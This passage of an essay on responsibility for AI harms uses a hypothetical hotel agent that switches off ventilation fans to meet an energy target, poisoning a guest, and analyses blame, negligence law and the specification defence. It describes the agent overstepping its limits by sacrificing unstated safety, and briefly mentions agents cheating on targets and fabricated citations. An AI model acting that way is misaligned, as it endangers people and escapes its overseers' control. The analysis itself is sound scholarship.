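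The chain may well be at fault too, but that doesn't clear the developer, because blaming one party doesn't leave less blame for another. The chapter discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design had several weaknesses. The chapter concludes that several people were morally responsible, and that the hard part is working out how responsible each was.

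### Whether leaving out a constraint is only an omission

The developer may also say that it did nothing to the guest and only failed to add a line to the specification. People generally judge failing to prevent harm less harshly than causing it.

One way to test whether the developer caused the harm or merely failed to prevent it is to ask what would have happened without the developer. If a heating engineer staying at the hotel noticed that the fans were off, guessed the danger and said nothing, her silence would be an omission, because the poisoning would have happened even if she had stayed at home. But if the developer had never taken the job, the fans would have kept running. The developer built and released the system that turned them off, and the missing limit was part of how it built that system. It therefore did more than fail to prevent the poisoning, just as the maker of a car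 without brakes does more than fail to prevent a crash.

Some of the developer's failures look more like omissions. The developer didn't cause the boiler to leak, and the hotel may have lacked carbon monoxide alarms for years. If the old fans had broken down on their own, the developer's failure to install a gas sensor would have been an omission. But the fans were protecting the guests, whether or not anyone had planned it, and the agent took that protection away.

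People can also deserve blame for a pure omission if acting was their job. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015), a paper on assigning blame when computer security fails, uses the film *Flight* to distinguish breaking the rules from causing the harm. In the film, a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before a flight, and the plane goes into a dive. The pilot broke the rules but did not cause the dive, which happened because the maintenance staff had not replaced a part.

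This separation could help the developer, which followed its instructions and caused harm anyway. Datta and colleagues describe a computer user who does everything the login procedure requires, including checking the server's identity with three independent notaries. All three give false answers, and the user sends a password to an impostor. The user's action is necessary for the break-in, but Datta and colleagues allow that someone in this position might not be blameworthy. However, the hotel developer made no comparable check.

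### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what a growing class of machines do, because nobody has enough control over them. He calls this the responsibility gap.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use, and nobody at the building had set it to skip the 34th floor.

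Matthias thinks such cases will multiply because programmers keep giving up control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can explain and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors to learn, and an agent may act where its maker can't watch. Society could avoid the responsibility gap by not using these machines, but Matthias considers that unrealistic.

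The philosopher Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that blaming the weapon does not solve the problem, because guilt, shame and punishment mean little when applied to a machine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the same reasoning to current AI agents. It argues that it is hard to blame any one user, developer or deployer, because none of them completely controls what an agent does on its own.

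The argument is weaker for the hotel than for the lift. Matthias treats the inability to predict a machine as an inability to control it, but a dog's owner who can't predict where the dog will run can still close the gate. Similarly, the developer could not predict the agent's decisions, but a minimum fan speed would have worked whatever the agent decided. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of their dangers, but he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. For the hotel it is the main point, because the complaint is that the developer released the agent without a limit, and a safer version was available.

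### Replies to the gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the debate as one between fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it.

Some writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls it "a mirage". It argues that a system either can govern itself by norms or cannot, and that current AI cannot do so at all. It concludes that no share of responsibility can pass to the machine, and that designers, deployers and operators remain responsible for their own choices. The argument is persuasive that the machine is not responsible, but it doesn't follow that some human must be responsible for every harm, and sometimes nobody is.

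*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) holds the designer responsible for an AI system's design and performance, and the doctor responsible for acting on its output. It treats any remaining harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated as bad luck, like a patient's unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug, and sees no puzzle about responsibility in such cases. Matthias says something similar about ordinary accidents, where society blames nobody and shares the cost. He and his critics disagree about how often AI causes harm of this sort. Matthias thinks unforeseeable harm is built into how learning machines work, while his critics think most of the harms in question belong to kinds that people could have foreseen.

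The handbook chapter sides with the critics but concedes that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences really are unforeseeable. It adds that this gap might matter less than people suppose. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent a repeat, and a programmer may be able to fix the system without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which a community can do in other ways, such as by holding a funeral. A poisoned guest might not be satisfied with either, particularly if the developer could have prevented the poisoning.

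Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that responsibility is often shared, because an agent acts as part of a collaboration with people, who are therefore at least partly responsible for what it does. In 2016 a Google self-driving car hit a bus after wrongly predicting that the bus would give way. In their version of the case, the passenger chose the destination but couldn't supervise the car, while Google monitored and updated it. They think it makes sense to hold Google at least partly responsible, and Google did accept some responsibility. The developer also influences how much supervision each party can exercise. The hotel agent acted without asking staff, so they had no opportunity to object. If it had shown them its plan for the night and asked for approval, they would have shared responsibility for the shut-off.

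Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, considers responsibility a "nonproblem" and would instead ask which incentives lead to good behaviour. These might include making designers pay even when they took every precaution. That is a reasonable way to decide who should pay, but it doesn't show whether the guest is justified in resenting the developer.

### Burgess and the downstream principle

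Burgess's argument in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would put most of the responsibility on the chain. It starts from promise theory, which studies how independent agents, including people, organisations and software, cooperate. The theory's basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another, because each controls only its own behaviour.

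Burgess derives his "downstream principle" from this. When one party offers something and another accepts it, the one that accepts has the final choice and is responsible for it. For example, a catcher can always let a ball drop, though people tend to think the thrower decides what happens to it.

In the hotel case, the principle moves responsibility along the supply chain. The model maker's language model suggests stopping the fans, but the application developer's software can reject the suggestion, so responsibility for acting on it passes to that software and ultimately to its owner. The hotel chain, in turn, didn't have to use the agent. Burgess gives the end user the final responsibility for using the whole chain of services, and adds that users have usually agreed to terms that put the risk on them.

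This argument favours the model maker more than the application developer, which accepted the model's output and let it control real equipment. A more basic problem is that the guest accepted nothing. The guest was physically furthest downstream, since the gas reached them last, but they had no offer to refuse. Burgess mentions third parties only in passing, when he makes the AI agent responsible for cleaning up "any mess" that involves them. The agent has no money to do this, so the duty presumably falls on its owner. Even if that settles who should clean up, it leaves open who wronged the guest.

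Accepting a product also doesn't clear the party that offered it. A seller of contaminated food is to blame even though the customer chose to buy it. The customer didn't know the food was contaminated, so they could have refused it only in the sense that they could have bought something else. The chain was in much the same position with the agent. Burgess partly allows for this, saying that when an agent can reason independently, one has to ask whether its makers promised reasonable safeguards and kept that promise, and that evidence of negligent policies might shift the balance of blame. On that view, the hotel dispute again depends on what the developer should have done before release.

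### A formula for degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to put numbers on this. They compare what someone did with what they could have done instead, and ask how much each alternative would have reduced the chance of the harm and how much more it would have cost. For each alternative:

degree of blame = (chance of harm from what they did − chance of harm from the alternative) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ *N*

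If the alternative would not have reduced the chance of harm, the first bracket counts as zero. If it would have cost no more, the extra cost counts as zero. The person's overall degree of blame is the highest result across all alternatives and always lies between 0 and 1.

*N* determines how much an option's cost excuses someone for not choosing it. Whoever makes the judgment chooses *N*, which must be larger than the cost of any option. The larger *N* is, the less the cost matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include cost because of cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, but did nothing and let Tom die. Bob's choice determined whether Tom lived, but people don't usually blame him, because the cost of saving Tom was so high.

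Suppose the hotel developer could have added a ventilation minimum for $40,000, and that this was its most expensive option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure costs in units of how bad an outcome is for the person, but dollars will do here. The result depends on how likely a poisoning was:

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a poisoning without the minimum | 5% | 0.05% |
| Chance of a poisoning with the minimum | 0.5% | 0.01% |
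| Reduction in the chance | 0.045 | 0.0004 |
| Degree of blame if *N* is $50,000 | 0.009 | 0.00008 |
| Degree of blame if *N* is $1 million | 0.0432 | 0.000384 |

The cost reduces the developer's blame by 4% if *N* is $1 million and by 80% if *N* is $50,000. Whatever the value of *N*, the developer is 112.5 times as blameworthy under the higher risk. The ratio is this large because the formula uses the absolute reduction in risk, not the share of the danger that the minimum would have removed, which was 90% in one case and 80% in the other.

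The results are useful mainly for comparison, because even serious wrongdoing can get a low score. Suppose drinking raises a driver's chance of killing someone on a particular trip from one in a million to one in 100,000. The driver's degree of blame for a death is then at most 0.000009, even if the alternative was a free lift home. The formula also doesn't directly measure how bad the harm is. A 4.5-point reduction in the chance of a stained carpet counts for as much as the same reduction in the chance of a poisoning, unless someone chooses a different *N*. The formula also ignores who bears the burden. Bob would have lost his own life, whereas the developer saved money by leaving someone else at risk.

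The formula has no term for whether the developer met the specification, so meeting it can affect the result only by changing a probability or a cost. For example, if the chain would have cancelled the contract over a ventilation minimum, insisting on one would have cost the developer more than $40,000.

The formula also assigns no blame to anyone who was certain that the harm would have happened anyway. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, people vote for a candidate whom the army is certain to install whatever the result, so their degree of blame for the outcome is zero. A developer that was certain a rival would otherwise build the same dangerous agent would also score zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the voters' score but point out that such certainty is usually unreasonable.

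Groups raise a related problem. If each of many fishermen reasonably expects the others to overfish, he can also expect his own restraint to change little, so each gets a low blame score even though together they destroy the fishery. Similarly, the model maker, the developer and the chain might each have counted on another firm to catch the danger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest scoring the group as a single person and then dividing the blame among its members, but they leave open how best to divide it.

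### The duty to find out

The most important limitation in the hotel case is that somebody has to supply the probabilities. A developer that never thought about air quality would have seen no difference between an agent with a ventilation minimum and one without. If we took the probabilities from that developer's own beliefs, its degree of blame would be zero, and developers could avoid blame by not looking for dangers.

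Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognize this problem, and say that we should use the probabilities the lazy doctor would have had after reading the literature instead of the doctor's own. The same applies to a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident unlikely. But we have to decide what someone should have read or checked before we can apply the formula, and that is most of what the parties in the hotel case disagree about.

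One partial solution is to score looking for dangers as a separate action. Suppose a hazard review would have cost $10,000 and had an even chance of revealing the danger, after which the developer would have added the $40,000 minimum. On the higher-risk figures, the review would have reduced the chance of a poisoning from 5% to 2.75%, at an average cost of $30,000. With *N* at $1 million, the developer's degree of blame for skipping the review is about 0.022, roughly half its score for leaving out the minimum. This approach blames the developer for a decision it knew it was making. It still relies on an estimate of what the review would have found, which the developer could not have made precisely in advance, but a firm can know that reviews of building controls often find something.

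### How developers see their own responsibility

Some developers have described their responsibility in terms much like those of the excuse. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that built AI systems. All six thought it useful to consider ethics but said their development practices did not do so. Most could name steps their company had taken to avoid or limit harm, but they ultimately passed the main responsibility to users. They largely saw their own responsibility as delivering a product that met expectations.

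The developers interviewed also thought that users lacked the technical knowledge to benefit from details of how the systems worked. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that this is in tension with expecting the same users to judge the systems' output for themselves. A respondent who worked on healthcare AI took a more personal view and felt directly responsible for some users' wellbeing. Six interviews can't show what most developers thought in 2019, and the systems the respondents had in mind were mostly much less independent than today's agents.

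*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of developers who build agents, found some of the same attitudes. It drew on interviews with 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on reducing risks in their agents. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their role. One, whose agent handled credit card enquiries, said "I'm the tech guy" and considered regulatory concerns someone else's business. The developers also disagreed about whether users were to blame. One thought the office worker using an agent was to blame if it worked badly, while another said nobody would want to fire an employee for an agent's mistake.

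Many of them had practical reasons for leaving safeguards out. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work involved, and nine mentioned time pressure. Several said restricting an agent made it less useful. Lee and colleagues found that developers tended to prioritize risks that threatened the product's success, such as poor performance or the loss of users. A developer might not have seen carbon monoxide in a bedroom as that kind of risk until someone fell ill. All 35 worked for one company, so other firms may differ.

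In the interviews reported in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), some participants thought responsibility for AI's effects on society was too diffuse to assign to any particular group, but one developer argued that developers could not avoid it by blaming their data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on who is responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. For nearly all of these risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible, and users as moderately responsible at most. Those ratings concern who should deal with a risk, which is not quite the same as who deserves blame after an accident.

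These opinions don't settle whether the hotel developer is to blame, but the IBM interviews suggest how a competent firm could overlook ventilation. An engineer who says that air quality was not part of the job may be telling the truth. But the firm decided what each job included, and if it assigned nobody to ask what the fans were for, it was partly responsible for its own ignorance.

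## Negligence: what the developer should have foreseen and prevented

A guest who sues the developer in negligence must show that a reasonable developer would have known about the danger and done something about it, even if this developer didn't know. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. In England the guest would depend on negligence even more, because strict liability generally doesn't cover pure software. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT's position that if nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the guest would bear the loss.

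### Duty of care

The developer had no contract with the guest, and at one time that would usually have ended the claim. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a New York court held that a carmaker owed a duty of care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that Judge Benjamin Cardozo based the duty on whether injury was foreseeable rather than on a contract. English law took a similar step in 1932 with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer that a friend had bought for her.

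The chain and the developer cannot cancel this duty by leaving ventilation out of their specification. But the specification can show whom the developer should have expected to put at risk. This one was for hotels, so the developer knew that people would be asleep in the rooms. If the chain had ordered an agent for ten empty warehouses and then installed it in hotels without telling anyone, the developer could much more plausibly deny owing the guest a duty.

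Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. For example, if a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases where an agent does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. The guest poisoned by carbon monoxide doesn't need this reform, because the injury is physical.

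A judge decides whether the developer owed a duty, and a jury usually decides whether the developer breached it, so a claim that fails on duty never reaches a jury. American states differ in how much the guest must show to establish a duty. According to Abungu, Oregon courts effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless strong policy reasons weigh against one, and New York courts look closely at the facts of each case. A developer in New York could therefore argue before trial that nobody could have predicted this particular shut-off.

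Abungu proposes that, when deciding duty, such courts accept that an autonomous agent may foreseeably injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing something other than what people intended). The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful. There is a precedent in Kentucky, where courts gave up a similar case-by-case approach in 2013, mainly because judges had been dismissing too many claims before trial.

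### The standard of care

If the developer owed a duty, the guest must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) identifies two main duties of software developers: to build reliable software and to give users adequate instructions. Herbosch expects courts to hold AI developers to a high standard as professionals, although American courts have hesitated to treat programmers as professionals.

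The chain's four-line specification does not set the standard of care. If it did, two firms could decide between themselves how safe a stranger had to be, and a client could lower the standard by writing less. A more demanding specification would not necessarily raise the standard either. If the chain had ordered scented air in every corridor and the developer had forgotten it, the developer would have broken its contract without being careless towards the guest.

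The specification is still evidence, and it could help either side. The lines about room temperature and fire alarms show that both firms knew the agent could affect guests' comfort and safety, so the developer can't easily argue that safety was outside the project. But suppose the project documents showed that the chain had hired a ventilation engineer to set limits in the buildings' own controls, and had told the developer so. The developer might then have had a good reason to leave airflow out. (Many American states also have a specific defence for makers who follow a buyer's design, unless the danger was obvious.)

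### The Hand formula

American judges and scholars often analyse carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on it. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Omitting the precaution is careless if:

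*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the ventilation minimum would have cost $40,000, a poisoning would cause a loss of $5 million, and the agent was to run at ten hotels for five years, or 50 hotel-years.

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of a poisoning in each hotel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected poisonings over 50 hotel-years | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Expected loss | $250,000 | $2,500 |
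| Cost of the ventilation minimum | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Careless to omit it? | Yes | No |

The two sides are equal at a yearly risk of 1 in 6,250 per hotel. Strictly, the comparison should count only the loss the precaution would prevent, and *B* should include the energy savings the chain would give up. If the minimum removed 90% of the higher risk and 80% of the lower one, it would prevent expected losses of $225,000 and $2,000, so the answers would not change.

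A developer also has to consider cheaper precautions. At the lower risk, it need not build a $40,000 minimum, but an email asking whether any of the hotels burned fuel indoors would have cost almost nothing. Failing to send it could be careless even with an expected loss of only $2,500. If the chain had answered yes, the developer would have had to raise its estimate of the risk, perhaps enough to justify building the minimum.

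Accident records give only a rough idea of which column is closer to the truth. The American hotel study described earlier found 24 incidents involving boilers in 14 years. If the country had about 50,000 hotels in that period, that is roughly one incident a year for every 29,000 hotels. Stopping the fans would have to add between four and five times that risk to justify spending $40,000. It might well add that much in a building with an old indoor boiler, and the average includes many hotels without one. The study also probably missed some incidents. The developer therefore needed information about these ten buildings, which the national figures couldn't supply.

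Some scholars reject this kind of calculation for physical injuries. Gregory Keating, whose work Abungu discusses, argues that tort law should require people to avoid physical harm as far as they reasonably can, rather than simply weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it. English judges consider the likelihood of harm, its seriousness and the cost of precautions, but rarely put numbers on them.

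Under either approach, a guest who is poisoned despite every reasonable precaution recovers nothing in negligence. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties.

### Whose estimate counts

As with the formula for moral blame, a developer that never thought of carbon monoxide cannot rely on its own estimate of the risk. Negligence law uses the estimate a reasonable person in the developer's position would have made, given what the developer knew or should have known at the time. A firm that sells building controls would have to match the knowledge of competent firms in that business, even on its first job. If nobody on the team understood ventilation, the guest could argue that a reasonable firm would have consulted someone who did.

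Courts try to exclude hindsight, which would make anyone think of the boiler, so it matters when the developer released the agent. A firm that released an agent in 2022 could not have read the 2026 tests in which agents overstepped vague instructions or cheated to reach a target, but a firm releasing one at the end of 2026 could have.

This kind of excuse has already become weaker for lawyers. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes early cases in which lawyers filed court documents citing judgments that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers often said they hadn't known that an AI system could make things up. Since 2024, several professional bodies have told lawyers to learn the limits of these systems before using them, which has made that excuse much harder to accept. Restrepo and colleagues also argue from a simplified mathematical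 model that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, but the published guidance is better evidence of what a reasonable lawyer should know.

### What the developer should have tested

Herbosch treats how well the system performs its intended task as the main evidence of a developer's care. There is no single way to measure performance, and the choice of measure determines what counts as an improvement. The hotel developer measured energy use and temperature, so stopping the fans looked like an improvement.

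Herbosch points out that some errors are worse than others. In software that looks for tumours, a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, although too many false alarms make the software useless. Similarly, if a hotel's carbon monoxide monitor misses a leak, someone can die, while a false alarm only wakes the guests. But staff may disconnect a monitor that gives too many false alarms.

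For an agent that controls ventilation in occupied bedrooms, a reasonable set of tests might include the following:

- Simulate a year of operation, list everything the agent turned off and for how long, and show the list to a heating engineer.
- Raise the energy target and see what the agent turns off next.
- Disconnect some sensors or feed the agent false readings.
- Run the agent in an empty part of a real hotel, with instruments measuring the air.
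- Have staff approve the agent's changes during its first few weeks.
- Repeat the main tests whenever the model maker updates the underlying model.

Although an ordinary energy simulation calculates heat and would not have shown carbon monoxide, it would have shown that the fans were off all night. A heating engineer who saw that would probably have asked about the air, so the developer could have found the problem without predicting a poisoning.

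Herbosch accepts that further improvement eventually costs more than it is worth, and that an agent need not outperform its competitors. Herbosch also expects developers to keep accurate logs and warn clients that the agent can make mistakes. A general warning would have done little for the guest, but a warning that the agent might turn off ventilation at night would have given the chain a specific risk to act on.

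The guest may struggle to prove which tests were missing, because the developer holds the records. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, a jury should be allowed to infer carelessness from its behaviour alone. Courts already permit a similar inference, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that don't normally happen without negligence. Ramakrishnan's examples include a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. Turning off a fan is less obviously a malfunction, and the developer would say the agent was meant to save energy, so the guest might still need an expert witness.

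Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If the hotel developer had done a hazard review, found the danger and ignored it, the review would have been the guest's best evidence. Holding developers liable for what they should have known makes them less tempted to skip a review, but only where a court is confident that a review would have found the danger. This is one reason Ramakrishnan thinks liability is not enough and wants independent experts or government bodies to check developers' safety work in advance.

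### Industry standards and regulation

A court can compare the developer's work with what others in the industry do. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the standard for English professionals such as doctors and architects comes from what competent members of the profession ordinarily do. Expert evidence and guidance from professional bodies help establish that standard. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the UKJT's final statement puts more emphasis on due diligence and checking AI outputs than the draft did. Firms that build agents for hotels have had little time to develop common practices.

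Common practice can be careless, as Abungu points out, so developers do not act reasonably merely because they all build systems in much the same way. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also decided by Learned Hand. Two tugs without working radios missed a weather warning and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because radios were cheap and available. The review of heating and ventilation prototypes described earlier found no formal safety layer between the language models and the equipment. The hotel developer could cite this as common practice, but a minimum fan speed is simple technology.

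Compliance with regulations is evidence of care in both England and the United States, but it is not usually conclusive. Regulations often set only a minimum, and regulators may not have had a product like this in mind. In 2018 most American states had no statute requiring carbon monoxide alarms in hotels, but that doesn't show that it was reasonable for a hotel to go without them. Breaking a safety law, however, is often strong evidence of negligence. In many American states it establishes breach if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and the defendant has no accepted excuse.

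ASHRAE, an American engineering society, already had a ventilation standard, 62.1, that sets minimum rates of outdoor airflow for many kinds of occupied space, including hotel bedrooms. The developer could have started from one of those rates without waiting for the chain to propose a figure. The guest's lawyer would probably emphasize this more than the lack of an AI standard.

Complying with a standard helps the developer show care only about the dangers that standard covers. A cybersecurity certificate wouldn't show that anyone had considered ventilation. The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, and following those rules voluntarily would be some evidence of care. But even a detailed log showing that the fans were off all night would not have protected the guest unless someone read it.

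### How general the foreseeable danger must be

The hardest dispute is likely to be over what exactly the developer had to foresee, because each side can describe the same accident in its own way:

| Description of the danger | Could a reasonable developer foresee it? | What could the developer do about it? |
|---|---|---|
| On one particular night the agent stops the fans while a cracked boiler flue leaks gas into one guest's room | No | Nothing specific |
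| An agent with an energy target shuts off ventilation while guests sleep, and the air becomes unsafe | Probably | Set a minimum airflow and monitor the air |
| An optimiser sacrifices whatever is left unstated | Yes | Look for what the specification left out |
| AI can cause harm | Yes | Not build the agent |

American courts generally do not require the developer to have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example of two equally drunk drivers, one of whom hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

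The guest must also show that the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", in the words of a Connecticut case Abungu quotes. A claim can fail if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable. Poisoning is a fairly predictable result of shutting off ventilation near a boiler. If damp had instead rotted a ceiling until it fell on the guest, the developer would have a better argument that the injury was unforeseeable.

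An English case, *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), turned on how broadly the courts described the foreseeable harm. A council had left a rotten boat on its land, and two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and left him paralysed. The council accepted that it should have removed the boat, because a child might have fallen through the planks. The Court of Appeal thought this accident was of a different kind and rejected the claim. The House of Lords restored the boy's award, because it was foreseeable that children would meddle with the boat and hurt themselves. Abungu lists it among cases where British courts have favoured people with physical injuries.

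#### The case for a general description

Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that courts should judge foreseeability in general terms when an AI system pursues the wrong goal. The specific failure is very hard to predict, but AI companies know about the general problem and sell their systems anyway. If courts required the specific failure to be foreseeable, companies could escape liability altogether and would have less reason to take care.

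Herbosch argues that a developer need only have been able to foresee the category of harm. Systems that do particular jobs cause recognisable kinds of harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. Abungu adds that much of an agent's unpredictability comes from its developer's choices, because the developer sets a goal and lets the system work out how to reach it. Abungu argues that using a complex model is also a choice, even if such models are opaque by nature. That argument is convincing in the hotel case, because the developer could have put the fans on a fixed timetable and let the agent control everything else.

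#### The objection that everything becomes foreseeable

Rachum-Twaig (2020) takes the opposite view, that the actions of AI-based robots are "almost inherently unforeseeable" and that negligence is therefore an inadequate framework. A defendant could add that everything is foreseeable if described generally enough, so courts would be imposing strict liability while calling it negligence. Lior's own examples include the well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips mines the whole earth for materials. If a court treats even that as foreseeable, it is hard to think of an accident that would be unforeseeable.

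Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that such liability could still encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models, and help injured people get compensation.

Herbosch concedes that more general AI might one day make even the category of harm unpredictable. Herbosch's 2025 assumption that existing systems do only specific tasks is already out of date, since a language model that runs a hotel's heating can also write software. But the hotel agent's tools limited it to heating and ventilation equipment, so the ways it could hurt someone were fairly easy to list.

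The objection works only against the broadest descriptions of the harm. A description is at a sensible level of generality if a reasonable developer would have known from it what to do. "AI can cause harm" is too broad, because the only response is not to build the agent. A description of one particular night's events is too narrow, because nobody could have prepared for them in that detail. "An agent with an energy target shuts off ventilation while guests sleep" is specific enough that a developer would know to set a minimum airflow, and an engineer could at least roughly estimate the risk for the Hand formula.

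The idea that an optimiser will sacrifice whatever is left unstated shows why a reasonable developer would have searched for gaps in the four lines, and ventilation would have been one of the first things to check. It doesn't by itself prove that the developer should have installed any particular safeguard. Foreseeability would still limit liability, because the developer should win if even a careful search would have missed the danger, as with the unknown reaction in the duct lining.

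### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce limited its July 2026 statement to harms that nobody caused deliberately. It found "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to them, according to SCL, but it expected outcomes to depend heavily on the facts of each case.

Its test for autonomous acts is whether "acts of the kind in question" were unforeseeable, which suggests describing the danger in fairly general terms. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* shows that the earlier draft raised almost exactly the hotel's problem, noting that AI can find unexpected ways to achieve an objective and that a reasonable programmer might have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. The hotel developer would rather argue about the manner of failure, which is narrower than the kind of act. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and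 liability* (2026) reports that the UKJT's position changed little in the final version.

The UKJT also thought that much would depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how much supervision someone exercised or should have exercised. Pinsent Masons takes this to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. The hotel agent worked at night with nobody approving its decisions, so the guest was relying entirely on the limits its developer had built in. (Whether the agent's autonomy could break the chain of causation is a separate question.)

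A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT thought an application developer was more likely to owe a duty if it had already sent out software updates to address safety risks. If the developer of the hotel's agent had sent out an update to fix an overheating fault, for example, the guest could argue that the developer had taken on continuing responsibility for the agent's safety.

The UKJT's more lenient view of model makers also covers insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. Such a model has so many possible uses that it may be difficult to show any particular one was foreseeable. The maker of the hotel agent's model may never have heard of the hotel chain. It would be in a weaker position if it had advertised the model for controlling buildings or helped design the agent. Otherwise, testing the model for this job was mainly the application developer's responsibility.

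### Why nobody is vicariously liable for the agent

Vicarious liability would let the guest avoid most of these arguments about the developer's own care, but the UKJT rejected it for AI systems because they lack legal personality.

Lior argues that American courts should extend employers' liability for their employees to AI. The person or firm best able to monitor and direct the agent would be responsible, often the designer early in the agent's development and the operator once such agents were in wide use. If several firms shared control, each would be liable for the full loss. An employer is usually not liable when an employee is on a "frolic", a private errand unconnected with the job. Lior argues that AI agents have no frolics, because everything they do serves the purpose their makers gave them. Under this approach, the developer, the chain or both would have to compensate the guest,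 however careful they had been.

Lior's main practical argument is that AI agents have no money to pay their victims. But vicarious liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong. To find negligence, a court would have to decide what a reasonable AI agent would have done about the fans, although no law requires an AI agent to be reasonable. Ramakrishnan also sees serious conceptual difficulties in applying the doctrine to foundation models. Lior makes a better case for a new form of strict liability than for applying the existing rule.

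If the hotel's night manager had seen a message that the fans were off and carelessly dismissed it, the chain could still be vicariously liable for the manager's negligence.

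## The defence of having followed the client's specification

The hotel developer's most direct answer to a negligence claim is that it built what the chain ordered. In many American states that answer can end the case. Under the contract specification defence, a maker who followed the buyer's design is not liable for a flaw in it unless the danger was obvious. The developer followed the chain's four lines, so the dispute is over whether those lines amount to a design.

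### The rule and its source

Courts usually trace the defence to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Restatements are not binding, but courts often adopt them. Section 404 makes a contractor who carelessly makes or repairs something liable in the same way as a careless manufacturer. Under comment a to that section, however, the contractor need not second-guess plans or materials that the client supplies, and is not liable if they turn out to be unsafe, unless they are so bad that a competent contractor would have seen a grave risk.

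The idea is older than the Restatement. In *Ryan v. Feeney & Sheehan Building Co.* (1924), a canopy collapsed and injured someone, and New York's highest court cleared the builder, who had followed the federal government's plans. At one time, a contractor was rarely liable to strangers once the owner had accepted the work. Most courts dropped that rule after *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, but they kept some protection for contractors who had only followed someone else's plans.

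In *Bynum v. FMC Corporation* (1985), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the usual reason for the defence, which is that an average contractor lacks the knowledge to re-evaluate the owner's design. A contractor with special knowledge may have to meet a higher standard. The law firm MGC Law adds, in an undated survey, that without the defence makers would have to hire experts to check every design a customer sent them. The firm reports that courts in more than 20 states have recognised the defence.

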